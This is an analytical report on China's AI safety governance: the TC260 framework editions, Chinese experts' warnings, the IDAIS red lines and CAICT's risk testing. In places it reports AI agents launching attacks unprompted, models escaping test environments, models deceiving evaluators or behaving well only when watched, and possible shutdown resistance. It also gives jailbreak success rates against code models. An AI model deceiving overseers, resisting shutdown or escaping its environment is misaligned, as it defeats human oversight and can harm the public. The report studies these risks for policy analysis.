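TC260 was more original on open-weight models. According to Sheehan and Singer, version 2.0 contained the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of these models, at a time when Chinese developers were releasing many of them and the government generally approved. The two risks they describe are that a flaw in a base model spreads to every product built on it, which version 1.0 had covered in a more general form, and that open models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models".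 Sheehan and Singer found the proposed remedy unsatisfying. TC260 asked only for stronger assessment of how flaws spread, which does not address criminal use.

TC260's attitude to open-source AI changed gradually over the three editions. In 2024 it recommended open-source AI to make China's supply chain more secure, and in 2025 it added the warnings. In version 3.0 it criticises open and closed models in the same entry. It says that people can remove or weaken an open model's safety mechanisms, and that nobody can repair every copy at once. It also says that one company builds a closed model's safety mechanisms, and that outsiders have trouble auditing them. That balance suits a country whose developers compete mainly through open models, but the criticisms of open models are serious, and TC260 could have left them out.

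Version 1.0 mentioned labour only in a vague phrase about AI "transforming traditional views on employment, fertility, and education". In version 2.0, TC260 wrote plainly that labour would lose value as a factor of production and that demand for traditional labour would drop significantly. This is an odd subject for a cybersecurity standards committee, and no obvious technical standard would fix the problem. The passage probably reflects worries circulating among policy advisers more than TC260's plans.

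Emotional dependence is a more tractable problem because regulators can require developers to change how a companion product behaves. TC260 warned in 2025 that people would come to depend emotionally on AI that interacts like a human, and that reliance on AI tools could erode their ability to learn and create independently. In version 3.0, TC260 mentions emotional dependence again, together with manipulation, in the passage on companion and care robots.

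### Five risk levels

In version 1.0 TC260 had proposed to grade AI systems without saying how. Version 2.0 has a scheme, which SESEC summarises. It uses three factors:

- the level of intelligence of the system
- the setting in which people use it
- the scale of that use

The result is one of five levels: low, moderate, considerable, major or extremely serious. Protective measures should then match the level.

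Suppose a chain of forty hospitals uses an AI agent to adjust patients' drug doses. The agent plans and acts by itself, so its level of intelligence is high. The setting is dangerous because a wrong dose can kill. The scale is substantial but well short of national. A grader might reasonably rate the risk "major", the fourth level. If a doctor had to approve each change, "considerable" would be easier to defend, and if every hospital in China adopted the agent, the grade might rise to "extremely serious".

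Two careful graders could disagree about each of these steps. Sheehan and Singer call the scheme "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic" and say TC260 wants each sector's regulators to adapt it. For the hospital agent, health officials would have to decide how many patients count as large-scale use and how much a doctor's approval lowers the risk. TC260 began recruiting participants to write a formal grading standard ten days after it released version 2.0.

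The scheme seems to fit hospitals, banks and power grids better than it fits frontier models. The developer of an open-weight model doesn't know how many people will use it or where, which leaves a grader only the model's level of intelligence to assess. A model that could help terrorists make a weapon might have very few terrorist users, so it isn't clear how a grader should treat "scale". TC260 kept the three factors in version 3.0, under the principle on agile governance, and set out the grading rules in an appendix of about three pages.

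### What version 3.0 added on agents, robots and networks

TC260 attributes the 2026 edition to a change in what AI does. Models had become better at long tasks, long memory and complex reasoning, and products had moved from "answering questions" to "executing tasks". The committee mentions work assistants, personal assistants and phones with built-in agents. The first section under application risks covers agents, which had become a mass-market product in China that year.

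The section is organized by the parts of an agent. Someone may steal its credentials, or its owner may give it more permissions than it needs. It may misunderstand its user's intention, or an attacker may replace its goal. The tools and plug-ins it calls may be poisoned, and its memory may leak or fill up with false information. Most of these are familiar security problems, and a company could start addressing many of them with existing methods such as limiting permissions.

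The appendix on agents takes up about nine of the Framework's 48 Chinese pages. The section on derivative risks, which range from jobs to AI escaping human control, takes up about two. This suggests that the drafters had more usable advice on agents than on derivative risks, though page counts are a crude measure because a practical subject needs more room than a speculative one.

The CAC issued joint guidelines on agents in May 2026, four months before TC260 gave agents their own section and appendix in the framework. Here the committee was partly following the regulator that guides it.

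The framework also has a separate section on "embodied" AI, which controls a robot, vehicle or other machine. TC260 lists four kinds of failure. Glare or a deliberate attack can deceive the sensors. A model's mistaken judgement can injure someone in a factory or an operating theatre. People may form unhealthy attachments to humanlike machines, or find that nobody is responsible for an accident. One faulty unit in a warehouse or drone swarm can set off failures in the rest.

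Wen Yuheng, an AI law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that agents and robots deserved separate treatment because they change how virtual space relates to the physical world. In the internet era, he said, people carried their real-world behaviour into virtual space, but now an agent's actions there have physical effects. He called this shift a structural change in governance. His fuller account is in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a repost of the interview on the overseas Chinese news site 华侨网. His argument seems right for robots and for agents that run equipment, but less so for an agent that books flights.

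The section on networks shows the biggest change in how TC260 thinks harm would come about. Version 1.0 describes people using AI to find vulnerabilities, crack passwords or write malicious code. Version 3.0 still includes human attackers, who can now launch complex attacks with instructions in ordinary language, but TC260 adds that an agent given a legitimate task may decide by itself to carry out an attack. A second box cites research and tests in which advanced models completed multi-step attack simulations and got past the limits of their test environments. TC260 warns that, in severe cases, autonomous attacks could cause widespread incidents without warning.

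TC260 also warns that defences built on fixed rules and known samples may fail, and that the uneven development of AI upsets the balance of security capabilities in cyberspace. Chen Yixin seems to raise much the same worry in his essay from the day before. Unlike Chen, TC260 treats an AI system's own behaviour as part of the problem.

The main new governance tool is the regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out new products under supervision and with some tolerance for mistakes. This is different from the sandboxes TC260 recommended to developers in 2024, which are isolated computer environments for testing models. In version 3.0, TC260 asks for regulatory sandboxes that are "flexible, dynamic, and controllable", and says in the opening principle that they should give new technology room for trial and error. The Framework includes them at least as much to protect innovation as to reduce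 risk.

### Who writes it, and for whom

TC260's name is on every edition, but the work has shifted between bodies close to the CAC. TC260 led the first edition and gathered opinions from across the AI community, according to Geopolitechs. For the second, the CAC credited the computer emergency centre CNCERT with organising specialist bodies, research institutes and companies, in an announcement translated by Geopolitechs. Sheehan and Singer report that the acknowledgements include Alibaba and Huawei. For the third, 新华网 lists the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own Data and Technology Support Centre among the drafters. The CAC guided the second and third editions.

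State newspapers tend to overstate the document's official status. Lin wrote in Science and Technology Daily that "the Chinese government" had drafted version 2.0 with outside help (*AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, 2025), and China Daily reported that the Chinese government had issued version 3.0 (*Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*, 2026). The CAC's announcement of version 2.0 calls it a technical document of the committee, which better reflects its legal weight.

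Chinese leaders have used the phrase about human control mostly in front of foreigners, so it matters whether TC260 writes for Chinese or foreign readers. If the Framework is diplomacy, its passages on loss of control may be there to make China look responsible. They are much better evidence of what officials intend to work on if the Framework is meant to instruct Chinese standards bodies and companies.

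Sheehan and Singer considered this question for version 2.0. On the foreign side, the text says TC260 created version 1.0 to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and promote consensus among governments. Both editions had official English translations, and version 2.0 called in places for international cooperation, such as sharing information about AI threats.

Sheehan and Singer found stronger evidence that the Framework was aimed at a domestic audience than at a foreign one. The first edition had led to Chinese standards within months, which is hard to explain if it was only for show. The CAC also released version 2.0 at its own cybersecurity week, "a thoroughly domestic event", when it could have waited a week for the United Nations General Assembly. At the UN, China presented a different and vaguer initiative about spreading AI through the economy. Sheehan and Singer concluded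 that the Framework was mainly a roadmap for the Chinese bureaucracy. They thought its purpose abroad was to lead by example, not to prepare for any particular agreement.

Version 3.0 doesn't change that judgement much. TC260 again included an English text and released the document at cybersecurity week, this time in Jinan. The document now names the World AI Cooperation Organization as a platform for international work, and the foreign ministry cited the new edition the next day. But the nine-page appendix on how to manage agents seems unlikely to have been written for diplomats. TC260 probably writes the technical parts for Chinese companies and regulators, and the preface and principles for both domestic and foreign readers.

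### How much weight the Framework can bear

The Framework is useful to forecasters mainly because it has to be specific. A minister can mention "risks and challenges" without elaborating, but TC260 has to describe each risk and propose a response. Those proposals show which risks the experts don't yet know how to address, such as those from open models in 2025.

However, the framework is a negotiated text. Specialists, companies and CAC staff all contribute, and an outsider cannot tell which of them wanted a given sentence. The CAC can presumably keep out anything it dislikes. Some entries are plainly political, such as the complaint in versions 1.0 and 3.0 that certain countries use export controls to disrupt the global AI supply chain. If a risk is listed, then, the CAC was willing to see it published, which is useful to know about a risk as sensitive as loss of control. Its inclusion doesn't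 show that most Chinese experts, or even most of the drafters, consider the risk likely.

The Framework is also not binding. Wen told state television that regulators can still measure companies against it, and that companies which follow it may win more trust from customers. If he is right, it could affect companies' behaviour before any rule exists. But Wen was speaking as a scholar about what regulators may do, and he gave no example of a regulator using the Framework this way. Analysts also disagree about how well it predicts binding rules.

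TC260 grades AI systems and their uses on five levels, but it does not rank risks such as political content, weapons and loss of control against one another. Sheehan and Singer counted nearly thirty risks in version 2.0 and called the Party's priorities among them a "key question". They expected control of political content to remain the top priority because it had been the main reason for China's binding AI rules.

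Neither the order of items nor the number of countermeasures is a good substitute for a ranking of risks. The first principle of version 1.0 lists threats to national security, then the public interest, then individual rights. Version 3.0 reverses the order and puts human survival last, apparently because the list now runs from smaller dangers to larger ones. Version 1.0 has three countermeasures against "cognitive warfare" and one against uncontrollable AI, but five against bad training data, surely because engineers know a lot about cleaning data.

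TC260 comes closest to ranking its aims in version 3.0, where it calls promoting the innovative development of AI the "first priority". It had already written "Prioritize the innovative development of AI" in 2024, so this is not a retreat from safety. In both editions it also calls preventing risk the starting point and the goal of the work, so officials on either side of an argument can quote the framework. But given the priority on innovation and the sandboxes, the drafters probably don't expect their warnings about self-improving AI to lead to limits on development, and testing and emergency controls fit the text much better.

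Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre who helped draft version 3.0, told state television that China urgently needed regular professional tests for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safety guardrails. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, another drafter, described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. Both remarks appear in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on China National Radio's website. Wang's list may be a better guide to the next few standards than the box on unexpected behaviour. It is short and practical, and it does not include tests for models that resist shutdown or deceive their examiners.

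## What Chinese scientists and policy advisers say

Some of China's best-known AI scientists have said publicly that they worry AI will escape human control. Others worry more about unreliable software, American power or China falling behind. Outsiders cannot tell which drafters of TC260's Framework share the worry about control.

Prominent Chinese experts seldom contradict Party guidelines, and some repeat messages that officials have given them, according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a 2026 essay in the newsletter Logogram. They can speak much more freely on questions where the leadership has no clear opinion yet. Most of the essay's examples come from speeches in Chinese to Chinese audiences, so they are unlikely to be propaganda for foreigners. But the author finds it plausible that some experts take up AI safety to look like members of a far-sighted global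 elite, especially those who started recently and have little of substance to add.

### Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi on superintelligence

Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, he compared advanced AI to a new species many times more powerful than humans. He added that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated", as Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) report in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*.

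By 2025 Yao was giving more technical reasons. In July he said that AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design, according to Yicai's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*. Programmers can often prove that a conventional algorithm will always give the right answer, but nobody can prove much about what a large model will do. Yao had warned in June that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". If he is right, testing is a poor substitute for proof, because a model might behave well only while someone is watching. TC260 raised much the same problem a year later.

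Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council in 2023 that people had given superintelligence no practical reason to protect humankind, and that finding one might take decades. He has also said that superintelligence might see humans as humans see ants. Both remarks appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American institute that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence.

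Zeng has made this argument in official media. In February 2026 he told a People's Daily commentator why safety should be the top priority, in an interview headlined "Better slow than sorry" (China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026)). Seven months later, Beijing rejected American calls for a slowdown. State newspaper editors were evidently willing to print Zeng's view, but that did not reliably indicate what the government would do.

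### Scientists who want to engineer safety

Huang Tiejun chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory, and has written about superhuman AI for longer than most. In 2015 he hoped that a machine "superbrain" would be less narrow-minded than people, but admitted it might be a devil instead of an angel. In 2021 he co-wrote a paper on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most tasks. The paper attributes these dangers to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and "uncontrollability of consciousness". Logogram's reviewer found the paper confused. For example, it proposes evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give AI human values, then calls that extremely difficult and says that only copying a whole brain would work.

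Huang signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause on the largest models. But in a mid-2025 interview, he said the answer to a sharp spear is a stronger shield, not a blunter spear. He gave no sign that he regretted signing. His academy has produced little safety research. A forecaster who took his signature as support for limits on development would have been wrong.

Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, came to the subject later but has put more resources into it. In 2024 he proposed a "45-degree law", which says that AI safety and capability should advance at the same rate, like a diagonal line on a graph. Nobody has a unit for measuring either one, so the idea is more a slogan than a law. But Zhou's laboratory has one of the largest groups of safety researchers in China, and an official of the state planning commission praised the idea in 2025, according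 to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). The idea probably appeals to officials partly because they can follow it by spending more on safety, without slowing AI development.

Zhou has since become more specific. In 2025 he proposed five levels of AGI, with safety standards for each. A level-four system, which would outperform 99% of human experts in many fields, would need to be able to reflect on and improve its own behaviour. A year later he spoke mainly about how to test models and agents throughout their development and use, according to Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*.

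Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, wants developers to build safeguards in from the start. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) reports that he called for more research to define "red lines", meaning things that AI must never do.

Zhang Bo, who helped found China's AI field at Tsinghua in 1978, has worried mainly about the systems people already use. In a 2022 speech he said that scientists had expected to lose control only of machines that rivalled human intelligence, but "we have already lost control" of rudimentary ones. He meant that neural networks are hard to control, a much milder claim than saying they might resist their operators. In the same speech, he dismissed the risk that people would use AI to make weapons and called deepfake fraud a significant present danger. On other occasions he has warned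 that people would lose control of machines smarter than they are. Zhang is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to stress such problems.

### People with other worries

Zhang Bo's 2022 priorities are probably closer to ordinary opinion in the Chinese AI industry than Yao's. Graylin attended the World AI Conference in July 2026 and found that loss of control was "largely absent from lab priorities", though some safety institutions were paying it more attention. Developers treated safety as a matter of following government rules, which they already found burdensome. They defined AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work", and people pursuing that goal have less reason to fear a new species.

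Graylin doesn't name his contacts and met them on one trip, but his account is a useful check on open letters, because people who consider a risk remote seldom organise a joint statement to say so. The wider profession also uses milder language. *Chinese groups call for global AI governance framework* (Jiang, 2026) reports that 16 Chinese scientific associations issued an initiative in April 2026 that called for AI to serve the public good and for people to guard against risks.

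Some Chinese writers see the United States as the main danger. Huang Rihan, a journalism professor, and Yao Haolong, then a master's student, wrote after ChatGPT's release that America was using its lead in AI to preserve its hegemony. They expected generative AI to divide the world into "haves and have-nots", and feared that Western countries would use it to manipulate public opinion. They also mentioned data leaks, crime and mass unemployment. In *Chinese Assessments of AI*, a pair of commentaries from 2024, Arcesati and Creemers note that such pessimism became more common in China after the United States restricted chip exports.

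In 2026 several of Graylin's contacts connected this grievance to safety. They argued that laboratories short of computing power would test less thoroughly, so the United States should sell China more chips if it cares about safety. The argument is self-serving but could be true.

Huang and Yao advised China to create regional organisations that would share AI technology and training data with other countries and help them build infrastructure. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is based in Shanghai and concentrates on helping developing countries build AI capacity. It resembles their proposal much more closely than anything China has done resembles Zeng's advice to go slowly. But resemblance alone doesn't show that advisers persuaded the Politburo, whether they are a journalism professor and a student, like Huang and Yao,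 or famous scientists who warn about AI.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023 with two foreign computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Participants have met five times and issued a joint statement each time.

| Meeting | Main warning | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Future AI may escape human control | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
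| Beijing, March 2024 | AI may pose catastrophic or existential risks "within our lifetimes" | Five red lines; registration of the most powerful models; a third of AI research budgets for safety |
| Venice, September 2024 | Loss of control or malicious use could harm everyone | Emergency preparedness agreements; safety assurance; research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Some existing systems already undermine their makers' controls | Safety assurance from developers; red lines that others can verify; AI that is safe by design |
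| London, April 2026 | Within a year, groups with few resources will have some state-level cyberattack abilities | Tests before release; delayed release where needed; identity checks; screening of synthetic DNA orders |

The Beijing statement is the most explicit about what AI must not do. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no system should:

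- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
- unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might do any of these things

Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross these lines. The signatories also wanted access to global markets to depend on whether an international audit found that a country's rules met global standards. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, signed, which is remarkable given China's fear that others will use safety rules to exclude it. The signatory lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks from AI* also include Huang Tiejun, Zeng, the Tsinghua policy scholar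 Xue Lan, the head of the AI company Zhipu, and the head of research at ByteDance.

The London statement is mostly about the nearer dangers of cyberattacks and biological weapons, and mentions loss of control only as a later risk. Tsinghua University published the full text in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed the statement, according to the university's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Minister Chen Yixin also put cyberattack near the top of his list that September, so the scientists and the security ministry had come closer on this risk.

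The London signatories went further on open-weight models than Chinese officials had. They wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing and delay a model's release, and to write these into a legal compact. They said delays were especially important for open-weight models because nobody can recall one after release. Chinese companies compete mainly through such models, so this was a difficult position for Yao and Zhang to endorse.

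### Fu Ying and Xue Lan

Fu Ying now leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. She has signed three of the dialogues' statements alongside Bengio, but she disagrees with him about open models. Bengio has warned that releasing ever more powerful open models could lead to catastrophe. In a February 2025 newspaper article, Fu accepted that open models may be easier to misuse but argued that their transparency helps people find problems, a position that suits Chinese industry.

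Fu also wants the great powers to set aside their rivalry when dealing with catastrophic risks. A 2026 commentary from her centre at Tsinghua University proposes that talks between China and the United States start with misuse. The two governments could, for example, agree on a voluntary list of unacceptable AI cyber activities. The commentary describes the main obstacle as more political than technical, and recommends against new sanctions before the talks.

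Xue Lan has probably had the most influence of this group on how officials think about regulation. He advises the State Council and chaired the science ministry committee that wrote the 2021 ethical norms. In April 2026 he and Zeng joined a panel on existential risk that Senator Bernie Sanders convened in Washington. Xue said that China learns by doing, starting with broad principles, adding basic regulations and then writing narrower rules as the technology develops, with government and industry cooperating throughout. He also proposed "safe zones" in which Chinese and American researchers could work on safety technology, shared standards and risk monitoring, according to Tsinghua University's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026).

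Xue has also proposed, with the scholars Jia Kai and Zhao Jing, that regulators sort AI risks by type and choose regulatory tools to suit each type. Zhang Bo had suggested a simple version of this in 2022. He wanted binding law and public scrutiny for deliberate misuse, and rigorous evaluation, supervision and remedial plans for accidents.

Police can pursue a fraudster who clones someone's voice, and labelling rules can make the fraud harder. When a hospital model misreads scans, there is no culprit to pursue, but doctors can test the model on scans they have already diagnosed. There would also be no culprit if a model one day resisted shutdown, and nobody has a test that could rule this out. Regulators who matched tools to risks would therefore act early on voice fraud and misread scans, but they might start with monitoring and research on shutdown resistance, however worried they were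 about it.

If officials follow Xue's scheme, the tools they have for dealing with a risk will predict rules better than how strongly experts warn about it. This would fit TC260's decision in 2024 to leave deception, which it could not test for, out of a draft standard. But one example is weak evidence, and the scheme describes how regulators should act, not necessarily how they do.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

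Several of these scientists and advisers belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States announced at a British summit in November 2023. Singer and colleagues trace CnAISDA to that summit and to Chinese scientists who were already worried about catastrophic risks by the late 2010s. The first sign they saw that China might set up its own institute came in June 2024, when Chinese panellists at a Beijing conference welcomed the idea. A month later, the Third Plenum called for AI safety oversight, which some people took as encouragement.

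Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then appeared to compete for the role, and new websites claimed to represent a Chinese institute. CnAISDA launched in February 2025, alongside an AI summit in Paris, as a network of existing institutions, so the government did not have to choose one group. Other countries' institutes had already formed an international network without China, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) presents the association as a bid for a place in international discussions.

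The association's members include Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and CAICT. CCID, an industrial research centre under the industry ministry, is also a member despite having little record in AI. Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to represent development interests against the safety specialists. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the association's website lists Yao, Xue, Zhou and Zeng among its leaders. Fu Ying has been its main public voice.

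The association presents itself a little differently at home and abroad. Its English name puts safety before development, and its Chinese name reverses them. The English version of its founding document calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese version calls only for early warning of such systems. The Chinese wording is weaker because a threshold would commit someone to measure a system and act on the result.

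In late 2025 CnAISDA still had no dedicated staff, budget of its own or Chinese-language website. The British institute had started with about £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. CnAISDA's link to the government was unclear until July 2025, when Huo Fupeng of the state planning commission confirmed that several institutions had set it up "with the support of the government". It has since worked mainly as a convener. In July 2026 it organised a private meeting on frontier AI and critical infrastructure, according to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026).

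Triolo, one of Graylin's co-authors, thinks foreigners were wrong to look for a single Chinese institute. He says Shanghai AI Laboratory builds the technical means of testing models, while Tsinghua and Zeng's institute in Beijing work out which risks to test for. This is a fair description of who has the expertise. But he found little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory had the legal authority to demand a company's model before release, and CnAISDA does not provide that authority.

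### Do these people influence policy?

Chinese academics have good access to officials. Zeng sits on the science ministry's AI governance committee, and Xi sent Yao a public letter of praise in 2024. After the Beijing dialogue that year, the scientists presented their red lines to senior officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers. In July 2025 Yao and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton met Chen Jining, the Party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the Politburo. Two CAICT employees who help to write China's standards signed the Shanghai statement the same month.

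Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, had the most direct access to China's leaders among these experts. He briefed the Politburo at its April 2025 study session on AI. Three months later he warned in Shanghai that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". Concordia AI thought this notable because he had not previously spoken in public about such risks. The speech is not evidence that he raised the concern with the Politburo.

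The experts' wording also reappears in official texts. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, note that the Venice signatories called for AI "emergency preparedness" in September 2024, and that TC260 released a draft emergency guide for generative AI that December. The parallel with the first edition of the Framework may be stronger. In March 2024 the Beijing signatories asked governments to register models above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, and six months later the Framework recommended much the same thing. Its scenario for uncontrollable AI also included self-copying and power-seeking, both of which the Beijing red lines would forbid.

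Neither parallel proves that the Venice statement influenced TC260. Chinese emergency law already divides emergency work into four phases, beginning with "prevention and preparedness", and TC260 used the same phases in its guide, so its drafters could have taken the idea from the law. Computing thresholds and self-copying AI were common topics in the international debate by 2024, so TC260 could have picked them up from many sources. Chinese work could also have influenced the Venice statement. Xue led the drafting of a Chinese paper that called AI safety a global public good two months before the Venice signatories adopted the phrase.

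Foreign readers are also likely to overestimate how common these worries are, because translators and advocates favour the most worried people. The MIRI memo, for example, quotes Yao, Zeng and Xue, but not Huang Tiejun on shields or anyone whose main fear is American hegemony. About 25 people with listed affiliations at Chinese institutions or companies signed at least one of the first four dialogue statements, and only Yao signed all four. Zhou Bowen attended the Shanghai meeting but is not listed as a signatory, though two of his researchers are. Singer and colleagues think the group has real influence, but still call its view a minority position in Chinese AI policy. They suspect that the government backed CnAISDA mostly to take part in international discussions.

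The best-documented case of influence is still the phrase about human control, which Xue's committee used two years before Xi did. But adopting the phrase placed no burden on anyone. The evidence of influence would be much stronger if regulators adopted an expert proposal that developers disliked, such as the delays for dangerous open-weight models that Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin endorsed in London.

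## How Chinese research institutes rank and test for AI risks

Unlike scientists who sign a warning about AI, research institutes often have to say which dangers should wait, because they must choose which models to test and which problems to take to a ministry first. Since 2025, several Chinese institutes have published choices of this kind as priority levels, severity ratings or thresholds.

A forecaster can learn more from a ranking of risks than from a list. If an institute lists 30 risks and a regulator has time to write rules on three, a forecaster with only the list would give each risk a 10% chance of being regulated. If the institute also picks out the four it considers most pressing, and regulators tend to agree with it, those four might deserve 50% each and the other 26 about 4%. TC260's Framework helps little with this because it grades AI systems and their uses, not risks. An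 institute's ranking can also mislead, because its method may put a risk near the bottom for reasons that have little to do with how worried anyone is about it.

### CAICT's priorities

CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, published a report on AI safety on 24 November 2025. It proposed prioritizing risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology is. According to AI Safety in China, severe and likely risks that current systems already show get high priority, though CAICT gave no examples. Data leaks by chatbots in certain industries get medium priority, because they are common and the technology is mature but each leak does limited damage. Loss of control over AGI gets "medium-low" priority, with CAICT rating its severity very high but its near-term likelihood low and the technology immature.

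A calculation of expected harm could easily reverse that order. Suppose chatbot leaks are certain to happen this year and will do one unit of damage, while losing control of an AGI has a one in 10,000 chance of happening this year and would do a million units. The expected damage is then 1 unit from the leaks and 100 from the AGI. Either CAICT thinks the chance is far smaller, or it was ranking the risks by something else, such as whether officials can usefully act on them now. The second explanation seems more likely for an institute that advises a ministry.

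CAICT's method marks loss of control down for both low maturity and low likelihood. These largely overlap, because a technology that does not exist yet cannot do harm this year. The ranking should therefore change quickly if the technology does, even if CAICT's view of the severity stays the same. CAICT called for long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

The report is weaker on what loss of control would look like. It divides model-level "frontier risks" into resistance to alignment and the development of self-awareness. Its evidence for self-awareness includes AI agents conversing in a non-human language, which shows very little, because computers routinely exchange data in forms that people cannot read. The report also leaves out CBRN risks. AI Safety in China found this surprising, because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had stressed those risks in public. A forecaster should probably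 not read the omission as a low ranking.

Other Chinese researchers have also used methods that give more weight to known risks. *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) grades the risks of language models as high, medium or low, using real security cases and a modified version of DREAD, a scoring scheme from software security. The original scheme scores the damage an attack does, how many users it affects, and how easily someone can discover, exploit and repeat it. Three of those five scores are higher for attacks that people already know how to carry out, and a danger without any cases would be hard to score.

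### CAICT's tests

CAICT's published tests mostly cover nearer-term problems. In July 2025 it released risk ratings for 15 open-source models that write code: nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Zhipu's GLM models and two from DeepSeek. This breakdown comes from *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of ChinAI, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's translation newsletter. CAICT rated one model a "controllable" risk, three low, nine medium and two high.

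The full results came out with the November report. When non-experts asked for attack code in ordinary language, they got working code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do harm without changes. The models rejected fewer than 40% of requests that used advanced techniques to get around their safeguards. When testers supplied existing code and asked for a malicious rewrite, the models resisted 53.7% of the time. CAICT warned that such models could make cyberattacks autonomous and widespread.

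CAICT did not name the two models it rated high risk. Companies register for its evaluations and receive certificates afterwards, which helps explain why CAICT gets so much cooperation and why it withholds the names. The anonymity makes the results much less useful to customers. A regulator could presumably ask for the names, but there is no public sign that one has.

Content control is also a focus of CAICT's testing. In a joint test with the financial technology company Ant Group, CAICT found that 6% of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1 model touched on sensitive categories, and called this a "new type of content security risk". In its November report, CAICT acknowledged that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values.

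In February 2026, less than three months after the medium-low ranking, CAICT added "frontier safety" to its main benchmark. AI Safety in China reports that the new category includes self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. The first edition of the benchmark, in 2024, included questions such as whether a model sought power, but the results CAICT published in 2025 covered only hallucinations and coding models. The first results of 2026 covered agents that run on phones and other devices. The agents seldom produced harmful content but often failed to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The tests CAICT announced for the rest of the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark, and it was unclear when the frontier tests would follow, so CAICT's testing schedule has so far matched the medium-low ranking better than the benchmark has.

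### The World Internet Conference's ratings

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) covers a wider range of risks. It groups them by their effects and rates each group on its severity and the evidence for it. Writers from Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance produced the report for the conference's expert committee, with comments from dozens of companies and institutes. Zeng Yi, Qiao Qian of Renmin University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the work.

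| Risk group | Evidence | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse and crime | Many incidents and rapid growth; strong evidence on cyberattacks and fraud | Substantial harm already, with incidents rising fast |
| Information integrity | False and synthetic content keeps spreading; detection is unreliable | Substantial harm already, with a widening reach |
| Critical systems | More high-risk uses; rising risks of failure, misjudgement and overreliance | Harm is increasing and could be significant |
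| Social cognition and structure | Slow, cumulative effects on jobs, education and thinking | Limited harm so far, but it accumulates |
| Catastrophic and existential | Little real-world exposure; mainly model tests and expert judgement | Some harm is emerging; the potential consequences are severe |

The writers consider misuse, information integrity and critical systems the most pressing risk areas. They base this on safety tests, expert assessments and the OECD's database of incidents reported in the news. The database had about 2,700 records for 2024, 4,600 for 2025 and more than 4,600 for the first eight months of 2026. The writers warn that more records don't necessarily mean more incidents. News outlets are also more likely to cover a deepfake of a presidential candidate than a model that hides its abilities in a laboratory, so any ranking that relies on news will tend to put fraud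 and false information near the top.

The writers use two scales to decide how to respond. *Urgency* depends on how much harm is already happening, how fast it spreads and how little time there is to intervene. *Potential consequences* depend on how far the harm could reach, how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it. Both scales rely on judgement and have no numerical cut-offs.

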